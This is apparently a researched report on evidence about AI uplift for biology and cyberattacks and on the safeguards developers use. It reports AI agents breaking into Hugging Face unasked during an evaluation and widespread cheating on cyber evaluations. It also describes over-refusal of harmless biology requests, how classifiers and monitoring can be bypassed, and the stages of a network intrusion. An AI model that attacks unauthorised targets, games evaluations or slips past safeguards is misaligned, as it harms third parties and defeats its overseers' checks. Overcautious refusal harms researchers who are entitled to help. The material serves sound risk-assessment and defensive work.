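| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
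|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 59 | 63 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Keeping cells alive | 42 | 53 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 14 | 12 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 9 | 14 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 | 8 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5 | 4 | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The clearest sign of a benefit was in keeping cells alive. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it. This comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out, possibly for reasons related to the help they received. The researchers also tested several outcomes without adjusting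 for the number of tests, which makes a chance finding more likely.

People with AI got further through the work even when they did not finish. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with AI was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because everyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. In a statistical model that accounts for this, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

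### Why nine completions settle so little

Only nine people completed the core tasks, and Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. If two more people with AI had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79, and the result would have been a small benefit from AI.

The group with AI had more successes in assembling the DNA and producing the virus (26 against 23), but fewer people in it did both. Without AI, 14 people assembled the DNA, 9 produced the virus, and 5 did both. With AI, 12 assembled the DNA, 14 produced the virus, and 4 did both. Anyone who did both had finished all the core tasks, because nobody could start on the virus before succeeding with the cells.

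The confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true baseline is 6.6 percent, AI might have cut the completion rate to about 1.6 percent or raised it to about 17 percent. The trial therefore cannot rule out that the models of mid-2025 doubled a novice's chance of finishing the work, left it unchanged, or reduced it.

The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8 percent of people would finish without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. Far fewer people finished, which made the trial much less likely to detect a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from 6.6 percent of people to about 12 percent. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90 percent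 chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate.

The result is more reassuring when the effect is expressed in percentage points than as a ratio. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 10 points fewer completions with AI to 7 points more, so the gain of nearly 22 points that the researchers had planned for is very unlikely. But that gain corresponds to a ratio of 2.1, which lies within the interval for the ratio. The trial therefore offers some comfort about how many novices can now do this work, but less to someone who multiplies a small existing risk by the uplift, because a doubling remains possible.

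Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95 percent interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95 percent probability of lying in that range if the model's assumptions hold. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5 percent. For the three core tasks together, they estimated a multiplier of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

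These are the best single estimates from the trial, and they suggest that a modest benefit is more likely than none. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished. It also uses results from the easier tasks to make up for the few successes on the hard ones, which is reasonable only if AI helps with both in a similar way. The two figures also show why multiplying the gains from each step can mislead. Three gains of 1.42 would multiply to 2.9, but the statistical model's estimate for the three core tasks is less than half of that.

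The trial was easier than reality in some ways, because it supplied the laboratory, materials and genetic sequences and did not require anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, because participants had only 156 hours and could not study the subject at home or ask another person for advice. After the laboratory work ended, but before they knew which participants were in which group, the researchers lowered the standard for success in producing a virus. The industry-backed Frontier Model Forum was one of the two funders named on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

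### Trained biologists

Trained biologists can already use the equipment, so the same model might make a larger practical difference to them. Most of the evidence on trained people comes from the developers, and none comes from laboratory work.

Anthropic has run several trials as part of its pre-release checks. According to Zhang and colleagues, novices who planned how to acquire a biological weapon did notably better with Claude Opus 4, which contributed to Anthropic's decision in 2025 to release that model under stricter safeguards. Such early trials were very small, often with eight to ten people. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked people with PhD-level training to write a plan for reconstructing a virus, and those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with the internet alone.

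A trial for Claude Mythos Preview followed in 2026, with 33 participants. The biologists with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference. However, the assessors considered none of the plans fully workable. In an earlier trial with novices, Anthropic also found that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

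The two trials cannot show whether trained biologists or novices benefit more from access to an AI system, because the tasks and models were different. The comparison also depends on how the gain is measured. The biologists' scores rose by a factor of about 1.7, compared with about 3.5 for the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues. In percentage points, the biologists gained more, about 27 compared with about 13. The ratios are hard to compare because the biologists started at 37 percent and would have reached full marks by improving 2.7 times, while the novices started at 5 percent and could have improved twentyfold.

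Not every trial with trained people has found a gain from AI. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, asked biologists with graduate training to assess an unfamiliar type of risk. Those with AI did slightly worse than those without it, though the difference was not statistically significant. Despite their training, some of those with AI believed the models' false claims about subjects outside their field.

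A written plan can also score well despite a mistake, because it earns marks for each correct part, while a single mistake can make a laboratory procedure fail. The trials with trained biologists therefore have the same limit as the planning studies with novices. They show that AI improves what people write, but not how much it would help them carry out the laboratory work.

### Why computer and laboratory results diverge

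The usual explanation for the gap is tacit skill. A chatbot can describe how healthy cells look, but the person at the microscope has to recognise them. Consistent with this, both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video shows how a movement is made.

The results for individual tasks fit that explanation less well. Keeping cells alive takes clean technique and a trained eye, and experts had expected novices to find it hard without a teacher. More than half of the people without AI managed it, and AI seemed to help most on this task. The task where AI gave no advantage in final success was assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty is working out the right pieces and materials beforehand. That is closer to the kind of problem models do well on in written tests.

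Wrong advice explains part of this. Hong and colleagues found that the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. People with AI requested materials for this task sooner than the others, but did not request the correct ones more often. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, as saying the models gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". A novice is unlikely to notice such a mistake before an experiment fails, and may not be able to tell afterwards what caused the failure.

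SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and conclude that a lack of tacit skill was not the only barrier. They also found that the 2026 models gave more accurate advice than those of mid-2025. In their example, the older model recommends the wrong approach to assembling DNA and the newer one recommends the right one.

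This affects how long the trial's result will hold. If bad advice held people back, newer models may already help novices more than the trial suggests, but if the main barrier was manual skill, better advice will make less difference. The work of Rodriguez and colleagues makes the first possibility more plausible, though it measures the advice, not what people would have achieved with it.

How people used the models may also have limited their gains. Four in ten of the laboratory participants with AI never uploaded an image, although a picture can help a model identify what has gone wrong. All participants had only four hours of training in using AI. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem: the models often did better without the novices. But their participants scored 77.8 percent with AI and 16.7 percent without it on a computer task that involved designing DNA fragments, using models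 from about the same period as those in the laboratory trial. Those participants could program and had a task set up for computer work, which may be why the models helped them more.

In the laboratory trial, people who exchanged more text with the models were not clearly better at keeping cells alive. Hong and colleagues see this as evidence against a simple relationship between more AI use and better results. But people who are struggling may ask for more help, which would hide a benefit. Participants with AI did become less convinced of its usefulness as the weeks passed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

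Benchmarks and laboratory trials also measure different things. Experts write most benchmark questions in technical language and include the details that matter, but a novice with a failed experiment may not know which details those are. A benchmark also marks each answer separately, whereas one mistake can ruin an experiment. If an AI model helps with the first 19 steps of a 20-step procedure but misleads the person on the last, every measure of progress will improve but the final result will not. Something like this happened in the DNA assembly task, where the group with AI was ahead at every step except the last.

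These explanations are compatible, and the existing trials don't show how much each contributes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes more cautiously that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. This fits the results so far, but it may not always hold, since the large laboratory trial tested one generation of models on people who had little practice with them.

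### What better trials would need

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested experts or used models from 2026. Newer models are missing partly because a careful trial takes months, while developers often release a model only days or weeks after finishing it. Developers released four new leading models while the laboratory trial was running, so the models it tested were no longer the best available when its results appeared in February 2026.

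A researcher who worked on the trial, writing for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, proposes running such trials about twice a year, independently of model releases. Developers would still use benchmarks for each new model, and the trials would show how far the benchmark scores could be trusted. This would work only if developers can still respond to a worrying result after releasing a model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

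Finding staff for these studies is harder than finding money. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Four people worked on the trial full-time for more than a year. Much of that effort went into designing the tasks and obtaining ethical approval, so a second trial should be quicker.

The low completion rate suggests running a larger pilot, which would have revealed that the core tasks were too hard, or giving participants more time. A trial is most likely to detect a benefit when a moderate share of participants succeed. Hong and colleagues also recommend recording progress step by step, which showed differences that were not visible in the number of finishers. But progress is a weaker measure of danger than completion, because a nearly finished weapon may harm nobody.

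Forecasts written before a trial are also useful, because they make it harder to claim afterwards that the result was obvious. Most of the experts and forecasters had expected AI to help more than it did, and several lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the result. The trial also measured how often novices succeed without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. If a future trial finds that AI raises the completion rate by 15 percentage points, researchers will know that the increase is about three times the rate without AI.

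Trials with experts will be harder to run than trials with novices. Skilled biologists are difficult to recruit for weeks of work, and they would gain little from help with procedures they already know. A useful trial would therefore have to give them an unsolved problem, for which there is no agreed measure of success. It would also need closer supervision, because the trial itself may produce dangerous knowledge.

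## How much of a cyberattack can an AI system carry out?

Hacking tests, unlike laboratory trials, require no physical work, so most of them leave people out and measure how far an AI agent, a model that can use software tools, gets by itself. They measure the AI's own ability rather than uplift, which is how much it helps a person. Testers usually compare the results with the time a human expert would take.

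In more than half of their attempts, the leading models of 2026 can take over a small simulated company network that has no defenders, starting from a foothold inside it. There is much less public evidence on networks with defenders, and some of it suggests AI attackers are fairly easy to catch.

### The stages of an intrusion

A cyberattack on a company usually takes several steps, because the first computer an attacker gets into rarely holds what they want. They begin with reconnaissance, finding out what machines and programs the company has and where the weaknesses might be. They then get into one computer, perhaps through a software flaw or a stolen password. The account they control can usually do little, so they try to give it more rights (privilege escalation) and collect other people's log-in details. These let them move from one computer to the next (lateral movement) until they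 can steal data or cause damage.

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of cyber tests, uses a similar list of stages. Security specialists also use the MITRE ATT&CK framework, a far more detailed catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein at Anthropic used this framework to classify real cases of attackers using AI.

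A model can be good at one stage of an intrusion and still fail to complete the whole attack. Completing it requires keeping track of earlier findings, choosing between several leads and recovering when one fails. Testers use short challenges to measure separate skills and simulated networks to measure the whole sequence.

### Single challenges

In a capture-the-flag challenge, testers hide a piece of text (the flag) in a vulnerable system, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the flag. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 96 short cyber tasks, sorted by the experience a person would need to complete them. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security. Apprentice tasks correspond to about one to three years of experience, practitioner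 tasks to three to ten, and expert tasks to more than ten.

No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But only 8 of the 70 tasks that AISI uses to compare models over time are expert tasks, so one unusually easy or hard task can noticeably change a model's score on them.

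Another test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 n-days (flaws that are already public) in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the test in July 2026. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the leading US models achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release its weights, achieved it on none.

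In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent, counting its best result from five attempts at each flaw. Part of that score may come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory does not explain the whole improvement. Astra also used two previously unknown flaws during this second test.

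### Measuring ability by the length of a task

AISI also uses its short tasks to estimate the longest task a model can complete reliably, meaning 80 percent of the time. It measures a task's length by the time a cyber expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates the model's limit from its successes and failures on these tasks.

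AISI expects Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, to succeed four times out of five on tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in AISI's tests. The model itself may take more or less time.

The 80 percent standard is stricter than the 50 percent researchers often use, and the difference matters for a long attack. A model with an 80 percent chance of succeeding at each of five independent tasks has about a 33 percent chance of completing all five, compared with about 3 percent if its chance on each task is 50 percent.

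In November 2025, AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the figure to 4.7 months (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). In a year, the length would multiply by about 2.8 at the first rate and about 5.9 at the second. The newer estimate is based on few models, but it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single one is left out. METR's measurements on ordinary software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

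Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI has not updated the 4.7-month figure, because it is unclear whether the two models mark a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

The test also has few difficult tasks left. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process.

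AISI can still calculate a task length only because of the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The limit allows a fair comparison between old and new models, but it understates what they can do, because an attacker could pay for more tokens.

### Attacking a whole network

A cyber range is a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 computers in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many as in the short tasks.

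In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The seven failed attempts must have averaged only about 18 steps, so Mythos Preview tended either to finish or to stop not much past halfway.

AISI soon tested a version of Mythos Preview from later in the model's training. In results published in May, this version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished in 3. With so few attempts, the newer version's improvement from three to six could be luck, since two equally able versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that range before.

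Cooling Tower simulates the network of an organisation with industrial equipment. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure revealed little about whether it could attack industrial controls.

A small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase how often a model completes all 32 steps. If every step were equally difficult and independent of the others, a model would need to succeed at about 96 percent of steps to finish 3 times in 10, and at about 98 percent to finish 6 times in 10. Real steps vary in difficulty, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

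By July, four closed models, which people can use only through their developers, had finished The Last Ones. The best two did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and UK AISI / CAISI gives an average of 28.5 steps for the most capable US models. Kimi K3, whose weights can be downloaded, averaged 17 steps and finished once. It was much less reliable, but it could do what only one model could do about three months earlier, in April.

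The cost of an attempt varies widely by model. At the developers' advertised prices, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. The two open-weight models were cheaper, at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, but they did not get as far. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. AISI did not run the open-weight models through their developers, so the actual costs may have differed.

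At these prices an attacker could afford many attempts, but repetition helps only if the failures are partly random. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If it lacks a skill the next step requires, a hundred more attempts may stall at the same point. AISI could not tell whether such stalls come from a missing skill or from trouble sustaining a long plan.

Ranges also differ in difficulty, so finishing one is weak evidence that a model can finish another. Sonnet 4.5 had a 50 percent success rate on the ranges in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, but no model finished The Last Ones until Mythos Preview did. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an independent set of ranges that other researchers can run, provides a check on the government results. It reports that leading models completed a "non-trivial fraction" of realistic attack tasks. They exploited real flaws in websites,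 moved through internal networks and in some cases got past defences on individual machines.

### What the simulated networks lack

AISI describes its ranges as easier targets than many real networks. They have no active defenders and no software to detect intruders, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers have also built in a route to full control, whereas a real attacker can't be sure that one exists. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it has access, but AISI cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

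How much an alarm system would change the results depends on how often it works. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the 32 steps had a 5 percent chance of alerting a defender who then stopped the attack. A model that finished 60 percent of its attempts on the undefended network would finish only about 12 percent. If the chance were 1 percent per step, it would finish about 43 percent. A model might also act more cautiously if it had evidence that the network was monitored. A model that often succeeds on an undefended network could therefore succeed often or rarely on a defended one.

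Alarms would also make repeated attempts less useful. A model that finishes 6 times in 10 has about a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. A failed attempt has no consequences on the range, but in a real company it might lead the defenders to close the route before the next attempt.

Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. AISI gives models fairly simple supporting software, and it found that results on the ranges were still improving when the models reached the limit of 100 million tokens. Cheating, however, could inflate scores. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how a model succeeded before they count the result.

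AISI said in April that it would build ranges with monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack. No post listed on its blog up to late October announced results from such a range, or any range result for GPT-6 Astra.

### Real software and better-protected targets

The most detailed outside test of Astra comes from Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI. Its FrontierCyber tests give the model a goal to reach on current software and devices, with no planted flaw and no predetermined route. The model may have to discover a flaw that nobody knew about. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The table gives success rates on these challenges and on Irregular's other tests.

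| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

The difficulty levels are Irregular's predictions, and they were not fully accurate, since both models solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones. More importantly, Astra barely improved on its predecessor at evasion, or avoiding detection, although it improved on almost everything else. A range without alarms does not test evasion, so progress on the ranges may overstate progress against real organisations.

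Finding a flaw in real software is also only part of an attack. Astra found a flaw in a common browser that let it run its own code, but the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. With the sandbox on, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to get through it. Astra also found a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's developers, in a widely used database system. Companies can repair these flaws once they know of them, so the discoveries help attackers only if attackers find the flaws first.

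Irregular found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", meaning systems with strong additional protection. But in tests by OpenAI's own specialists, Astra built a complete browser attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control. OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating for cyber ability partly because of these results.

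The two accounts could both be accurate, because the companies tested different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Together, the accounts suggest that Astra can defeat some strong protections on a single computer. To attack a well-run organisation, it would also have to avoid detection across many computers, and Irregular's results on evasion are less impressive.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, as only modestly better on cyber benchmarks. But Mythos Preview was already close to the maximum score on some of AISI's short tasks, so it left little room for improvement on those.

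AI agents have also attacked a real company. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to attack it. Hugging Face fended off the attack, but the technology news site The Decoder reports that this took real effort. This suggests that such agents can threaten working systems even when people are defending them.

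### Where AI attackers fail

The security company Ensign InfoSecurity tested ten leading AI models and published its results in August 2026. All ten broke into the test system, which Ensign called a "trivial task". At least half then struggled to consistently steal log-in details and move between systems, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*.

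Ensign's finding does not necessarily contradict AISI's results, even though The Last Ones begins after the break-in and consists largely of the later stages. A finding about half of the models is weak evidence about the best ones, and an attacker needs only one good model. The models AISI tested also vary widely, from some that stop around step 11 to some that usually finish. Ensign's finding is a better guide to what an attacker can expect from a typical model. It also suggests that companies should not rely entirely on keeping intruders out, since the later stages give defenders more chances to stop them.

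Horizon3, which sells automated security testing, studied whether AI attackers fall for decoys. Defenders have long planted false files and log-in details that no employee has a reason to touch, so opening one reveals an intrusion. One example is a fake file named "passwords.txt" (security blogger hrbrmstr, *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, 2026). Horizon3's researchers Prinos, Brush and Denton compared 21 AI models from ten providers with 47 human red-teamers, people who attack systems to test them. The comparison covered 10,962 decisions by the models, according to the company's summary, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026).

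The models took the decoys 78.5 percent of the time, while the humans took them 37 percent of the time. Some models, including leading ones, took them more than 90 percent of the time. Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, attributes this to the models' training, which included public vulnerability reports, where an exposed password file is a typical find, but little about how real companies arrange their networks.

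The difference grows when a network contains several decoys. If an attacker encountered three and each decision were independent, a human would avoid all of them about 25 percent of the time and an average model about 1 percent. That would make decoys a cheap defence. However, a decoy only raises an alarm. A person or program still has to stop the attack, and an AI attacker may need only minutes for work that takes a person hours.

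How long this weakness will last is uncertain. Antani says that well-placed decoys combined with a quick response can make AI attackers "completely obsolete", but his company has a commercial interest in the subject, and he accepts that a capable attacker may recognise the deception. Attackers could tell a model to treat anything that looks too easy as a possible trap, and developers could train it to do so, perhaps unintentionally. A more cautious model might be harder to catch, but it would probably also pass over some real passwords and so might take longer to succeed.

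## What stops an AI system from answering, and where does that protection end?

Many of the tests described so far measured models with some of their safeguards switched off. The public uses the same models with several layers of protection in place. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse, use classifiers to screen requests and answers, reserve the least restricted version for vetted users, and review and ban accounts.

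The most cautious closed models refuse direct questions about dangerous biology roughly 95 percent of the time, and many other models refuse less than half the time. Only the first two layers of protection are part of the model, so only they remain when a developer releases the model's weights. People can remove the second layer cheaply.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can filter training data by using a program to remove documents on chosen topics before training starts. This reduces the dangerous knowledge anyone can extract from the model, so the protection should last even if the developer later releases the weights. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues argue in *BioTIER* (2026) that the material worth removing, such as ways of obtaining dangerous pathogens, is a tiny part of a literature of tens of millions of articles.

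The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer from March 2026, describes filtering as promising but at an early stage and tested only at small scale. A related method, unlearning, tries to remove knowledge after training. Researchers often judge it by whether the model's score on the WMDP questions falls, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cautions that a lower score does not show that the ability is completely gone. A model that fails the test questions may still contain enough knowledge to help with a real task.

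Filtering training data also makes it hard to grant exceptions to legitimate users. If a vaccine researcher needs virology that was filtered out, verifying their identity does not restore it, and the developer has to train a second model or supply the documents. A model that can search the web may still find what the developer left out.

Not all developers filter their training text for weapons information. Reflection, an American company that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026, removed duplicates, sexual content and personal details from the training text. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company also excluded malware and attack code, but deferred filters for particular harms to future models.

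### Training the model to refuse

Reflection's account of Beam shows how refusal training works. The company gave a model its safety policy along with a request, and collected several answers. A second model discarded answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Reflection then removed the policy and trained Beam on the remaining answers, so that Beam would learn to apply the policy without seeing it. In a later stage, Reflection rewarded Beam for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

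The reward stage raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3 percent relative to the previous version, but it also lowered the rate of answering harmless requests by 10.5 percent. A later stage, which merged the safety-trained model with a more capable one, reversed much of both changes. The finished model refused 88.9 percent of harmful requests and answered 81.5 percent of harmless ones. Most of the harmless requests it refused were on sensitive subjects. On a sample of ordinary conversations, it refused only 2.3 percent of the time.

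Marshall and colleagues at SecureBio measured both kinds of mistake in biology. Fifteen specialists wrote 398 requests that a model should refuse when they come from the general public and 144 that it should answer. The researchers put each request ten times to each of 52 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most cautious and refused 96.4 percent of the dangerous requests, while the least cautious model refused 5.6 percent.

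Sonnet 4.6 also answered only 76.3 percent of the 144 harmless requests, wrongly refusing about 34. Most of the refused requests were close to a dangerous topic, so the people affected are mainly those such as virologists and biosecurity researchers. Most of the other models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless requests, largely because they refused few requests of any kind.

The test covers only single, direct questions, so it doesn't measure what happens when someone persists or disguises a request. It also counts any answer as a failure, even a wrong one. On one topic, which the researchers did not name, most models answered every question, and even the four most cautious models overall answered up to 83 percent.

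Refusal rates also change after release. When the researchers repeated the test on four leading models in July 2026, weeks after the first run, only Claude Opus 4.8's rate was unchanged. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 67.2 to 52.3 percent and Grok 4.20's from 80.2 to 68.0 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent. A test before release is therefore weak evidence of how a closed model will behave a few months later.

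Scores from different testers are also hard to compare. SecureBio found that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b refused 47.1 percent of a set of dangerous requests, while Reflection found that it refused 61.3 percent of the same set. Both teams used three AI models to judge what counted as a refusal, and one of Reflection's three was gpt-oss-120b itself.

A strict model offers little protection if the user can ask a different one. The least cautious model answered 379 of the 398 dangerous requests, and adding five others raised the total only to 388. The four leading closed models refused more in July, but about 60 percent of the requests still got an answer from at least one of them. Opus 4.8 answered no request that the others all refused. The less cautious models also tend to be less capable, so their answers may be less useful to an attacker.

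### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier is a separate model, so a developer can improve it without retraining the main one. Gemini's higher refusal rate seems to have come from such an improvement. None of its refusals in May came from a filter outside the model, but almost all of them did in July. Its results on harmless questions changed by no more than about 2 percentage points, so developers can sometimes strengthen protection with little effect on legitimate users.

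Classifiers matter most when the model itself refuses few malicious requests, because much of the protection against misuse then has to come from outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test on computer security tasks without the additional safeguards Anthropic applies in normal use. Opus 5.5, which was released in September, helped with legitimate and dual-use tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

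The main drawback of classifiers is that they also block harmless requests. These vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a very accurate classifier would mostly block students and scientists. If a million biology questions included ten dangerous ones, a classifier that caught 95 percent of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocked 1 percent of the others would stop nine or ten dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones.

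Anthropic has been trying to block fewer legitimate requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August 2026 the company cut biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85 percent but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 followed in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), in early testing it blocked about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests and 40 percent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1.

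Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, as well as penetration testing, in which security workers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. An older Claude model answers these requests instead. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, but the number of blocks cannot confirm this, because it would fall whether the classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests or missed more dangerous ones.

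A classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. Anthropic disclosed in August that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded the verdict it had published in February (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The figure counts all exchanges without the filter, whether or not they concerned weapons, and contractors are a narrower group than the public. However, the gap lasted almost a year at a company whose models are among the most cautious in SecureBio's test.

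### Vetted users and banned accounts

Developers can avoid some wrong refusals by giving trusted users a less restricted model. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. Organisations can apply for it through two verification programmes, one for life sciences and one for cybersecurity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI similarly offers trusted users GPT-Rosalind-6, which refuses less than GPT-6 Astra.

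Deciding what vetted users should be able to do is harder. Marshall and colleagues propose three tiers of access. Anyone could ask about ordinary biology, verified scientists could also ask about dual-use research such as general methods of virus engineering, and the model would refuse to answer a narrow set of the most dangerous questions for nearly everyone. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a paper that introduces a set of biology tasks for AI agents, makes a similar proposal. Accredited researchers could get help with designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory robots, but no one could get help with evading synthesis screening.

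Vetting takes time and favours people who belong to an institution. A company or university laboratory can show what it does, while a student or independent security researcher may struggle to qualify. Vetting also cannot rule out misuse by someone with real credentials. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

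Anthropic could act in that case because it can see how people use its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists offline monitoring, which looks for misuse after the conversation, threat intelligence, and manual vetting of users who are exempt from the classifiers. Reviewers can notice a pattern across many conversations that each look harmless, but they may notice it only after the user has the answers. Someone who loses an account may also open another or switch to a different company's model. Monitoring also means that a company may examine legitimate users' confidential research.

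The layers would provide much more protection together than separately if their failures were unrelated, but a request that looks innocent enough to get past the model may also get past the classifier. Most of the novices Zhang and colleagues studied showed no sign of difficulty with the safeguards of mid-2025, though several developers have since strengthened theirs.

### Capability thresholds

Developers do not apply every layer to every model. A developer may promise stronger safeguards for models that reach a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. The table shows three companies' recent judgements about these thresholds.

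| Developer | Threshold | Ability it covers | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Helping to make known chemical or biological weapons | Opus 5.5 has reached it |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | Helping to make novel ones | Neither Opus 5.5 nor Mythos 5.2 has reached it |
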